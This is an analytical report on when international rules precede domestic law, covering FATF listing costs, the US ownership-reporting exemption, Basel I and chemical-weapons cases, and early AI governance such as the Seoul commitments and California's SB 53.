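The rules do not usually require banks to go that far. FATF says that grey-listing a country does not call for extra checks on every customer connected with it, and American banks must follow American law, under which a FATF listing is just one consideration. But a large market can give FATF's recommendations some of the legal force they lack, as the European Union has done. EU law requires a list of high-risk countries, and in October 2023 that list included 23 of the 26 countries on FATF's two lists. The exceptions were Turkey and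 two EU members, Bulgaria and Croatia, which were ineligible because the list covers only countries outside the EU.

Researchers disagree about how much countries actually lose. White & Case summarises several estimates:

- Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) studied international payment messages from 2004 to 2014. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from the rest of the world, but the study did not find a matching fall in payments out of those countries.
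- Morse (2019) studied bank flows from 2010 to 2015 and found that listing reduced cross-border liabilities, which are debts that banks owe across borders, by about 16 per cent.
- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, used machine learning and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

These percentages measure different things, so the smallest one doesn't necessarily mean the smallest loss. Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 billion and receives $40 billion a year in payments from abroad. It would lose up to $4 billion in payments under the first estimate. Under the third, it would lose $7.6 billion in capital, which might be most of what foreigners invest there in a year.

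The size of the third estimate calls for some caution. Kida and Paetzold also put the falls in direct investment, in shares and bonds, and in other investment at 3, 2.9 and 3.6 per cent of GDP. Those add up to 9.5 per cent, more than their estimate for the fall in total inflows. Separate estimates need not add up exactly, but a gap that wide suggests that none of them is very precise. White & Case also advises governments on getting off the lists, so it has a commercial reason to say that being listed is expensive.

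Payments out of listed countries did not fall. If foreign banks were closing their accounts with a country's banks, payments in both directions would probably fall. The finding is more consistent with delays and extra questions about particular transfers than with a country being cut off.

In a study commissioned by Germany's development agency, Morris and colleagues looked at 173 countries from 2000 to 2019. They found that listing was associated with worse results on several economic measures, especially from 2008 to 2015. From 2016 onwards, it was associated with some better results, such as higher stock market values and fewer bad loans. They suggest that this may be because FATF had by then restricted the grey list to countries working on an agreed plan, so investors had come to expect their removal.

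The paper warns that such correlations do not show that listing caused the changes. FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and investors may avoid the same countries for the same reason. The paper's statistical model allows for lasting differences between countries, but it can't fully separate the effect of a listing from that of a political crisis that began in the same year. The current grey list includes Haiti, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen, where investors have many reasons to stay away that are unrelated to FATF. The black list's effect is even harder to isolate because all three countries on it are also under international sanctions.

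Listing probably reduced financial flows to many countries, at least before 2016, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the loss. FATF's influence may not depend on an accurate estimate, because a finance minister who reads that a listing could cost 7.6 per cent of GDP will take the threat seriously even if the true figure is 1 per cent.

Complying also has economic costs. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's trade fell by 3.7 per cent in the four years after an evaluation, presumably because stricter checks make transactions slower and more expensive. The fall was smaller for countries whose rules had become more like those of their trading partners. Foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 per cent over the same period. These effects fit the view that a common standard costs less to follow as more countries adopt it, and they may help explain why governments comply even when they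 were never in danger of being listed.

### Laws on paper and effects on crime

FATF's own ratings suggest that many countries have the laws but don't get the results. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Yet Fracassi and colleagues found that technical ratings across all countries averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, about halfway between partial and large compliance. The two figures cover different groups of countries, so they don't measure the size of the gap. A gap is plausible, though, because few poor countries can afford skilled financial investigators, while almost any country can copy a statute.

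Even countries with money and staff can have trouble making the laws work. Malala's study of Nigeria and Kenya found that agencies failed to collaborate, often because one had the legal authority while another had the information or equipment. A new statute may only add another agency that needs to cooperate.

Peer review seems to affect what authorities do. Fracassi and colleagues found that countries undergoing an evaluation detected and acted on 31 per cent more money-laundering cases than countries that were not. The schedule determines which countries are under review, so this is better evidence than a comparison of well-rated and badly rated countries. The finding also reflects more than compliance on paper, since someone has to investigate those cases.

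The purpose of the recommendations is to reduce the crimes that produce dirty money, but the study found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud in the four years after an evaluation. Fracassi and colleagues caution against concluding that the policies do not work. The crime data are poor, four years may be too short for new laws to change behaviour, and better detection can raise the number of recorded crimes while deterrence lowers it.

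These are reasonable excuses, but there is still little proof of the benefits of this expensive system. Fracassi and colleagues cite estimates that complying directly costs $200 billion to $400 billion a year, and that authorities intercept or confiscate between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit money. The second estimate leaves out any crime that the rules deter, which could be a large part of their value. Still, there is far better evidence that FATF has spread laws than that it has reduced crime.

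### The American exemption from ownership reporting

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives companies' ownership reports, issued the detailed rule in September 2022, and reporting began on 1 January 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

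FATF's low rating in 2016 may have helped the law's supporters, but the timing is only weak evidence that it did, and Congress also had domestic reasons to act against anonymous companies, including tax fraud.

National Law Review's *2026 Updates to Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced it would not enforce the requirement against US citizens or domestic companies. The Treasury issued an interim rule that month exempting them. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what Americans had already reported. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

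The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the requirement burdened millions of law-abiding business owners. Many commenters on the interim rule also worried about privacy and the security of the database. American banks must still ask their corporate customers who owns them, but the exemption removed the central record that investigators could have searched without knowing which bank to ask.

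FATF's assessors visited the United States in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), and their mostly favourable report came out on 1 December. The United States was rated high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes and compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 recommendations. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that US authorities won 6,441 convictions of individuals for money laundering between 2021 and 2025.

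The other two outcomes, ownership transparency and the supervision of businesses outside finance, got the lowest rating. Ownership transparency had also received it in 2016. Supervision received it because lawyers, accountants and estate agents still lack comprehensive duties to prevent money laundering. An opinion piece, Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, quotes the assessors' finding that the ownership rule now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million it was originally meant to cover. The assessors also wrote that the United States had not shown that such a narrow rule was proportionate to the risks.

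FATF put the United States in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to correct the main deficiencies, but did not put it on the grey list. The American ratings were good overall, so this is not clear evidence of favouritism. Its ten weak technical ratings would have been enough for enhanced follow-up in the previous round, but were only half the number that led to a review. FATF has also grey-listed some of its own members, including South Africa and Turkey, which were both on the list in October 2023.

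The scoring allows a country with strong ratings elsewhere to fail completely on one subject without risking a listing. A poor country with weak courts, banks and police has no such margin. The United States would also have less to fear from a listing than almost any other country, because pressure through the banking system is likely to work least well against it. Banks can stop dealing with a small economy at little cost to themselves, but few international banks could do without dollars.

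The three-year deadline is also weak. FATF adopted the report in October 2026, so the deadline falls around October 2029, nine months after President Trump's term ends. The administration that created the exemption will probably never have to answer for a missed deadline.

This episode also weakens the argument that a domestic law makes an international promise credible. Senator Markey wanted laws because one president's promises do not bind the next. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over a veto, but officials later removed most of its effect, without a repeal, by using their authority to write exemptions. A foreign government that had relied on the Act would have needed to know how much discretion it gave the Treasury.

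Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons* (2026) points out that a future administration could use the same discretion to bring the requirement back. But FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the about 15 million reports it had received from domestic companies before the exemption. If the Archives agrees, a later government that wanted to meet the FATF standard would have to collect the information again.

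## Conditions that let the international rule come first

Basel I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the FATF recommendations each led many countries to adopt rules they had not had before. Their circumstances were very different, so it is not obvious which of their features a new agreement would need, but seven are plausible candidates.

Success here means that many countries adopted a matching domestic rule after states agreed on the international one. This is a low standard, since countries can meet it without enforcing the rule.

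### Seven conditions and how each could fail

A condition that every agreement meets by definition would explain nothing, so each one below comes with a way to fail.

1. A leading state already has a similar rule. This fails if no leading state had a law or regulation covering most of the same conduct when states settled the text.
2. Staying out is costly. This fails if a state that ignores the rule keeps the same trade, finance and market access as a state that adopts it.
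3. The rule has a legal route into domestic law, because officials hold delegated authority or because the treaty itself requires a statute. This fails if the rule needs a new statute and no state has a legal duty to pass one.
4. The rule is precise and outsiders can check it. This fails if competent assessors could disagree about whether a country complies, or if nobody outside the government can get the facts.
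5. The regulated industry accepts the rule. This fails if the industry's main firms campaign against it.
6. Obeying does not hand a rival a decisive advantage. This fails if a state that obeyed while its rival cheated could not recover after finding out.
7. The harm allows years for enactment. This fails if most of the harm would happen before a typical member had passed its law.

The legal route is the easiest condition to meet, because either of two arrangements satisfies it. Outsiders will find the condition about rivals the hardest to judge, since it depends on what a government believes it would lose and how soon it expects to detect cheating.

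The table applies the list to the three cases and gives a reason wherever the answer is open to dispute.

| Condition | Basel I | Chemical Weapons Convention | FATF recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state has a similar rule | Mostly. The United States had its 1983 statute, but nobody had a finished risk-weighted rule. | Partly. Washington already meant to give up most of its stockpile, but no country had a law admitting OPCW inspectors. | Yes |
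| Staying out is costly | Yes for Japan and Germany, which risked exclusion from New York and London. Elsewhere the loss was mainly one of reputation. | Yes for staying outside the treaty, no for failing to legislate. | Yes, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the cost. |
| Legal route | Yes. American regulators could act alone, and the EU could legislate. | Yes | No. The recommendations call for statutes but oblige nobody to pass them. |
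| Precise and checkable | Partly. The ratio was exact, but regulators could define capital generously. | Mostly. Inspectors can check declared plants, but Syria hid part of its programme. | Mostly. Anyone can read a statute, but rating its effectiveness takes judgement. |
| Industry accepts it | Divided. A common rule protected American banks from foreign competition but was expensive for Japanese and German banks. | Probably. The Senate passed the American bill unanimously after adding protections for companies. | No. Many banks lobbied against it. |
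| No decisive advantage for a rival | Yes | Yes for the United States, which planned to destroy much of its stockpile anyway. | Yes. A tax haven can win deposits without threatening a large financial centre. |
| Years for enactment | Yes | Mostly. Aum Shinrikyo attacked before Japan had its law, but such attacks are rare. | Yes |

The FATF column shows that neither industry support nor a binding legal duty is strictly necessary. Simmons (2001) found in *The International Politics of Harmonization* that most banks lobbied their governments hard to reject American-style record-keeping, but FATF's standards spread anyway. Countries also had no legal duty to adopt most of those standards. The one partial exception is that FATF asked countries to ratify a 1988 drug-trafficking convention, which requires them to make laundering drug profits a crime.

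All three cases largely meet the conditions on a prior rule, on rivals and on time. These conditions may be necessary for an agreement to succeed, but the cases can't show whether they are, because there is no case without them for comparison. Theories of how rules spread offer some reasons to expect either answer.

### Rules that markets reward and rules they punish

Simmons explains why the United States needed sustained pressure to spread its money-laundering rules but much less to spread bank capital standards. She starts with a financial centre large enough to regulate without waiting for others, in practice the United States, often with Britain. She then asks whether other countries gain by copying the new rule or by doing the opposite, and whether their response hurts the country that went first.

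Countries benefited from copying the Basel rule on bank capital. A bank often can't tell how sound a foreign bank is before lending to it, and a respected capital rule offers some reassurance. Once the large financial centres had the rule, banks from countries without it looked risky. By 1994, all 129 countries in a Bank for International Settlements survey had some kind of capital requirement, and 92 per cent reported using risk weights like Basel's.

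A country could gain by refusing to adopt rules against money laundering. Suppose ten countries offer secret bank accounts and each holds $10 billion of suspicious deposits. If nine of them end bank secrecy, much of their $90 billion may move to the tenth, which can also raise its fees. Each country that adopts the rule therefore gives the others more reason to hold out. Bankers in Liechtenstein said that even a mild duty to report suspicious customers threatened the country's competitiveness.

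In 1986 the United States was the only country where money laundering was a crime, and it first tried to pressure other countries on its own. A 1988 law, the Kerry Amendment, required the Treasury to negotiate with other governments so that their banks would record cash deposits above $10,000, and allowed the president to shut an uncooperative bank out of the American clearing system. The threat achieved little, partly because the Treasury opposed it and partly because foreign banks might have built an alternative system or their governments might have retaliated. FATF, which the G7 created the following year, relied on joint pressure instead. Turkey, for several years the only member that had not made laundering a crime, changed its laws after FATF sanctioned it.

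Simmons also describes a rule that spread with hardly any organised effort. In the 1990s, foreign companies had to report their accounts under American rules to list their shares in New York. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz first did so, its 1993 profit of DM615 million became a loss of DM1.8 billion. Many European companies still adopted American or similar international rules because they wanted access to investors. The United States lost little if other companies kept their national rules, so it had no reason to set up an enforcement body.

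On this theory, an agreement needs an enforcer mainly when countries profit from ignoring it and hurt a powerful state by doing so. That fits the gaps in national chemical weapons laws, since a small country without such a law does no visible damage to the United States. The theory fits FATF less well. Fracassi and colleagues found that stricter checks did less damage to a country's trade when its trading partners had similar rules, so legitimate businesses can gain from wide adoption even while criminals take their money to the last country with lax rules.

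According to Lyngen, the United States and Britain became less concerned about uniform standards after Basel I, once their own banks had rebuilt their capital. This casts doubt on Simmons's assumption that the dominant centre will keep its own rule whatever other countries do. Staying out can therefore become less of a disadvantage after an agreement, because the countries that created the disadvantage may lose interest in maintaining it.

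Simmons also helps to explain why financial regulators prefer soft law. Markets and technology change so fast that a treaty would be out of date by the time it was ratified. But soft law is not always fast. *A Paradigm of Global Financial Regulation* (Zaring 2014) compares three networks of national regulators that worked on common standards before the 2008 financial crisis. The banking network moved fairly quickly, the securities network more slowly, and the insurance network very slowly. Delegated authority removes one obstacle, but regulators still need a reason to agree.

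### Large markets and strong regulators

The political scientist Daniel Drezner doubts that one dominant country is enough for effective global regulation. In a 2007 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he argues that agreement among the great powers is necessary and sufficient. He measures power largely by the size of a state's market, so at the time the great powers were the United States and the European Union.

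Whether the United States and the EU agree on a common rule depends on adjustment costs, meaning what each would lose by changing its existing rules. These are highest where people have invested in the current rules and can't easily move to other work, as in farming. The two had already adopted different rules for genetically modified crops when they tried to agree on common ones. Neither could persuade the other to change, and the rest of the world split between the two systems. They did agree on the technical management of the internet, where both saw large benefits and had little to change, but not on online privacy and speech, where adjustment costs were much higher.

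A prior rule in one leading state can become a template for other states, but conflicting rules in two leading states can prevent an agreement. Both powers had regulated genetically modified crops at home first, and the conflict between their rules was a large part of the problem.

Drezner and Simmons disagree less than they seem to, because Simmons writes about finance, where the United States and Britain are unusually dominant. But in food or consumer products, the EU is big enough to refuse an American rule. In Cato Unbound's *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (2007), Drezner added that the rise of Asia would add more great powers and make agreement even harder.

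Small states have little influence in Drezner's account. They can block decisions in bodies where every country has a vote, but the great powers can then negotiate elsewhere. For example, when developing countries won an exception to drug patent rules at the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter terms. If he is right, the disadvantages of staying out explain why follower states adopt a rule, but not why the great powers agreed on it.

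Other scholars think market size matters less than having a capable regulator. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman 2008) compares two industries in which the same large markets had very different influence. In 1990 the EU accounted for 37.8 per cent of world pharmaceutical sales and the United States for 31.1 per cent, yet drug companies everywhere feared the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than their own regulators. By 2003 the American share had risen to 49.1 per cent and the European share had fallen to 27.8 per cent, but European regulators had become more influential.

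The EU was the dominant regulator of cosmetics. It maintains lists of permitted and banned ingredients, while the United States leaves most of the industry to regulate itself. The ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations essentially copied the European rules in 2003, and China banned many of the substances on the European list in 2007.

Bach and Newman explain both patterns by regulatory capacity, which is greater when a regulator has expert staff, clear authority over the whole industry, and the power to punish firms, above all by keeping them out of the market. Suppose a company loses access to a market if it is caught breaking the rules there. If access is worth $100 million and the regulator catches 5 per cent of violations, the company's expected loss from breaking the rules is $5 million. If access is worth $70 million and the regulator catches 60 per cent, the expected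 loss is $42 million. The smaller market therefore has more influence over what the company does.

The pharmaceutical figures fit Drezner's theory poorly, because influence moved in the opposite direction from market share. But they come from one industry, both markets were large throughout, and the theory can hold even if influence does not follow every change in sales. The cosmetics case is stronger evidence that a large market has little influence over a subject it barely regulates.

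Bach and Newman expect one of three outcomes. If one large market has a strong regulator, that regulator will impose its rules on foreign firms. If two do, the two regulators can cooperate. If neither does, markets will be left without common public rules, which they think is typical of new markets at the technological frontier. Farrell and Newman (2010), in *Making Global Markets*, apply similar reasoning more widely, arguing that the order in which countries develop their regulations affects what each government wants from an international rule and how strong its bargaining position is.

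This theory is the most favourable to the domestic-first argument, because under it close cooperation between large markets requires strong regulators on both sides. But those regulators don't need to have matching rules already. From the 1990s, American, European and Japanese drug regulators worked together on common testing standards, and by 2003 nearly sixty topics had reached the stage of official guidelines. Many covered matters on which the regulators already agreed, but some set new common definitions, for instance of toxicity tests. In those cases the domestic regulators already existed, but the shared rule was first agreed internationally.

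### How an international standard changes domestic politics

Simmons and Drezner mostly treat a country's preferences as settled before negotiations begin. Newman and Posner (2018), in *Voluntary Disruptions*, argue that soft law can change those preferences. Every country has groups that want to change its rules and groups that want to keep them, and an international standard can strengthen one side against the other.

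*Voluntary Disruptions*, a set of slides by Posner and Newman, explains how an international standard can help reformers change domestic rules. Reformers can say that experts wrote the standard, that it is neutral, and that it proves an alternative to the current rules exists. The standard also creates new places to argue, such as international committees, where a group that keeps losing at home may do better. If the reformers win, their government may then support further international rules it would once have opposed.

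This fits how governments and businesses have used the threat of a FATF listing in domestic arguments. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds that banks and regulators in poorer countries favour international banking standards because they want a better reputation abroad, while politicians there hope to attract foreign capital. Ideas from international policy circles also contribute to this support.

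An international standard can also strengthen its opponents, as Basel II did when it gave American community banks a threat to organise against. Newman and Posner's theory allows for either result, so it is hard to use for prediction. Its main lesson for the list of conditions is that an industry's acceptance can result from an agreement, so an early survey of firms might be a poor guide to whether they will eventually accept the rule.

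### Four agreements outside the original three

Any list of conditions will fit the cases it was drawn from, so the Biological Weapons Convention, the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, Security Council resolution 1540 and the global minimum tax are a slightly fairer test of this one.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not meet the condition that outsiders can check compliance. It has no inspectors, so its members must rely on consulting one another and sharing information voluntarily. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while a member, and only defectors exposed the programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The United States rejected a proposed method of checking compliance because it might have revealed companies' proprietary information.

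The Biological Weapons Convention led to some national laws even though it has no system for checking compliance. Japan passed an implementing law before it ratified in 1982, while the United States passed a criminal statute long after it had joined. Such laws can spread without checks because a country can ban its citizens from making biological weapons whether or not anyone inspects the government's own laboratories.

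Wasil and colleagues conclude from five security agreements that checking compliance is essential. Their conclusion is more convincing for agreements that restrain governments. Even then, inspectors may need help from others to find violations. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then found that Iran had broken its obligations. Their findings helped lead to United Nations sanctions. Nobody had the power to investigate Soviet biological laboratories in the same way.

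The Anti-Bribery Convention requires its members to make bribing foreign officials a crime. It spread a rule that a leading state, the United States, had already adopted by statute in 1977. Before the convention, an American company that refused to pay a bribe could lose a contract to a foreign competitor that was free to pay. In Simmons's terms, other countries profited from not copying the rule, and American exporters bore the cost. Her theory correctly predicts that the United States would seek an agreement with some form of monitoring, and the convention's members do review one another's laws.

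The case also helps to define a decisive advantage. American companies lost some contracts because of the 1977 statute, but the United States kept it for years anyway. A government can tolerate losing some exports each year, but it would be much less likely to accept a disadvantage that it could never reverse.

Resolution 1540 has the strongest legal route of the seven. The Security Council ordered every member of the United Nations to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The order applied to governments without their having to sign or ratify anything. But countries can decide much of what their laws contain, and those that do little face hardly any consequences.

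Nearly all of the 63 countries that still lack the minimum chemical weapons laws belong to the United Nations, so both the resolution and the Convention required them to legislate. Without the resolution, more countries might lack these laws, but a legal duty to pass a law does not guarantee that a country will pass it.

The global minimum tax comes close to the opposite arrangement, because the rule itself penalizes countries that stay out. Governments agreed on a minimum tax rate for large multinational companies. If one country taxes a company's profits below that rate, other countries can collect the difference. Suppose the minimum is 15 per cent and a country charges 5 per cent on a profit of $100 million. Another government can collect the missing $10 million. The company saves nothing from the lower rate, and the low-tax country gives up revenue for no benefit.

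Many countries enacted the international minimum tax, but the US Congress did not. The United States already had its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits, so a leading state had a reason not to adopt the international rule. Other governments later agreed to exempt American groups from the main parts of the system. As Drezner would expect, staying out did little harm to a country powerful enough to negotiate an exemption.

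### What seven cases can prove

None of the conditions is necessary for states to sign an agreement, but two are the most likely to be necessary for matching domestic laws to spread.

The first condition is some earlier regulation or firm policy in a leading state. All seven cases had this in some form, though it was weakest for chemical plant inspections. The theories also lead us to expect it, because an international rule needs someone who knows enough to draft it and has the power to get others' attention.

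The other condition is that obeying the rule does not give a rival a decisive advantage, at least if the rule is meant to restrain powerful states. The evidence for this is thin. The condition seems to have held in most of the cases, but a government that apparently thought biological weapons worth having joined the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. That case shows that a treaty can fail when a government wants what it bans and nobody can check compliance, but it does not show how much each factor contributed.

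Having time to enact laws may also be necessary, but these cases can't establish that. They all involved harms that would continue for years or happened rarely, so a law passed late could still do some good.

The other four conditions look helpful but not essential. A penalty for staying out makes follower states act faster but has less effect on leading states. Checks make a law more likely to restrain a government. A legal route and the industry's consent make adoption easier, but FATF got its standards adopted without either.

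Seven cases are limited evidence even for these modest conclusions. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of those combinations. Seven successes could also easily share a condition by chance. If a fifth of all successful agreements lacked a given condition, seven picked at random would still all have it about 21 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.21).

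These seven cases are also not a random sample. The United States helped shape all of them, and all of them resulted in an agreement. A study of what makes agreements possible would need failures as well, because successes alone can't show that a condition is insufficient. The failure over genetically modified crops, for example, shows that earlier domestic rules in the leading states are not enough.

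### Whether a prior rule concedes the argument

A defender of the domestic-first argument could accept every example on the list and still say that they support it. If an international rule spreads only after a leading state has regulated at home, Basel, FATF and the Anti-Bribery Convention are domestic-first cases. The United States wrote a rule, found that regulating alone was costly, and got other countries to follow. Their adoption shows only that a country can copy a rule, which is not in dispute. Bach and Newman's work strengthens this objection because it suggests that close cooperation between two large markets needs a capable regulator in each.

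The domestic-first claim is that each country must regulate at home before it can bind itself internationally, but the cases show at most that one leading state must go first. Japan and Germany, both large economies with powerful banks, accepted the common capital ratio without first adopting it at home. If one country's rule is enough to start the process, the others don't need their own rules before they join an agreement.

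The earlier domestic rule can also fall far short of matching the international one. For both bank capital and chemical weapons, the United States already had a policy and capable officials, and the international agreement supplied much of the detailed rule.

Waiting for every leading state to legislate could make agreement harder. Companies and officials gain a reason to defend each new national law, and the laws may differ. On Drezner's account, the best time to agree may be after leading states have built regulators but before they have committed to conflicting rules.

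This reply works well against the claim that domestic law must always come first, but it is less convincing when applied to a leading state that has neither a regulator nor a settled policy. None of the seven cases clearly shows such a state binding itself to a demanding rule. The nearest example is the United States accepting inspections of its chemical plants, and even then Congress could give the job to existing departments.

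## Which came first in AI so far

Governments have issued many declarations about AI and passed a few laws, so we can already check which came first in some places. The table lists the main dates before the diplomacy of late 2026 and the American state laws that take effect after it.

| Date | International text | Domestic law |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD principles on AI | |
| 2023 | | China's interim rules on generative AI services |
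| 17 May 2024 | Council of Europe adopts the text of its AI convention | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit: company safety commitments and two government statements | |
| 13 June 2024 | | EU AI Act |
| 29 September 2025 | | California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 |
| 15 May 2026 | EU ratifies the Council of Europe convention | |
| January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| 2028 | | Illinois starts to require yearly independent audits |

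China's domestic rules came before any of the 2024 texts. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Pasqua describes Chinese regulation as broadly consistent with some international principles but mainly reflecting national priorities. The EU AI Act is dated three weeks after the Seoul summit, but it is too long to have been written in that time. The American states are therefore the best place to look for a law that followed an international text and was influenced by it.

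### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Longterm Wiki, they included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for measuring the risks of its models before and during deployment. Each also promised to define thresholds of "intolerable" risk and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

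While the companies had undertaken to stop at some point, governments undertook only to discuss where that point should be. In the leaders' statement, ten countries and the EU affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

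Companies made the main promises, so the commitments are not an agreement between states, and they count as soft law only under a broad definition. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had led a scientific report for the summit, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

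### How SB 53 compares with the commitments

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 sixteen months after the Seoul summit. It was the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

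The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires such a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The framework must explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft.

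Both texts centre on published frameworks and thresholds that developers choose themselves. The main difference is that SB 53 has no equivalent of the promise to stop. A developer must follow its own framework, so a promise to stop becomes enforceable if the developer includes one.

A company that writes a weaker framework takes on less legal risk. Suppose one company's framework rules out releasing any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, while another's only requires senior managers to review such a model before release. If both companies release such a model, and the second holds its review first, only the first has broken the law, because it ignored its framework.

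SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and large developers that break the rules face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### Whether California's drafters drew on Seoul

The legislative record contains little evidence that Seoul caused SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a 29-page analysis of the bill, names three inspirations: an earlier California bill, SB 1047; the EU AI Act; and a report by experts whom Newsom had convened. It does not mention Seoul, though citing an international commitment would have been an easy way to defend the bill. The law firm ZwillGen also traces much of SB 53 to the expert report.

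California was also working on AI risks before the Seoul commitments could have influenced it. Newsom ordered state agencies to study them in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. That bill was stricter than SB 53 and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is closer to what the companies promised in Seoul. Since the legislature had already been willing to pass SB 1047, it probably did not need the commitments to persuade it to pass SB 53.

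Seoul may still have had an indirect effect through the companies. The legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can enforce.

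The Seoul summit helped to cause the law if it led companies to publish frameworks and those frameworks made the law easier to pass. Nobody has shown that the summit led companies to publish them. Companies may have done so to reassure customers, to head off regulation or because their competitors had, and some would probably have published frameworks without any summit.

There is better evidence for a second indirect route. The committee relied on the *International AI Safety Report* for much of its account of the dangers. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, led by Bengio, wrote that report for the summit that followed Seoul. The series of summits therefore gave Californian legislators evidence about the risks, and the legislators were learning from it more than obeying a commitment.

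Comparing California with other places also weakens the case for Seoul. Australia and Japan signed the Seoul Declaration, but Pasqua, writing after SB 53 had become law, found that Australia had no AI-specific law and Japan had no comprehensive one. California passed SB 53 without being a signatory. The state's AI industry may explain the difference better than anything governments signed.

California's SB 53 came after the Seoul summit, so it counts as international-first by date, but the summit probably influenced it only weakly. The law also does not show what the United States can do nationally, because a state law does not create a federal regulator or a national rule.

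The law may do more to bring in later international rules. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and it requires California's technology department to consider guidance from international bodies when recommending changes to the law's definitions. If governments agreed on a good standard for testing models, some of it could become practice in California without a treaty.

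### New York, Illinois and borrowing between states

New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act when California's governor signed SB 53. Both bills required safety frameworks and incident reports, and they defined the risks in similar terms. The version New York's legislature passed was tougher in some respects, requiring incident reports within 72 hours and allowing penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

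Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to the lawyer Tam. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also included independent audits, from 2030, but legislators dropped them to meet industry objections. That debate may have influenced Illinois's audit rule.

The signs of borrowing are stronger within the United States than from Seoul. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it. Anthropic's draft federal law, which it shared with members of Congress in 2026, uses language from California's laws, including the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). SB 53 does not copy text from Seoul in this way.

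### The OECD definition and the Hiroshima code

The evidence of copying is much stronger for the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU AI Act and SB 53 use almost the same words. SB 53 describes an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy".

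Such distinctive wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, though California could have taken it from the EU rather than the OECD. But a definition imposes no duties. The EU needed to define AI in its law whatever the OECD did, so the OECD affected the content of the Act but not the decision to pass it.

The OECD's wider principles are weak evidence for the same reason. Pasqua reports that the OECD lists more than 900 national policies and initiatives in over 80 countries that align with them. Principles as general as fairness and transparency are easy to align with, and many of those governments would presumably have endorsed them anyway.

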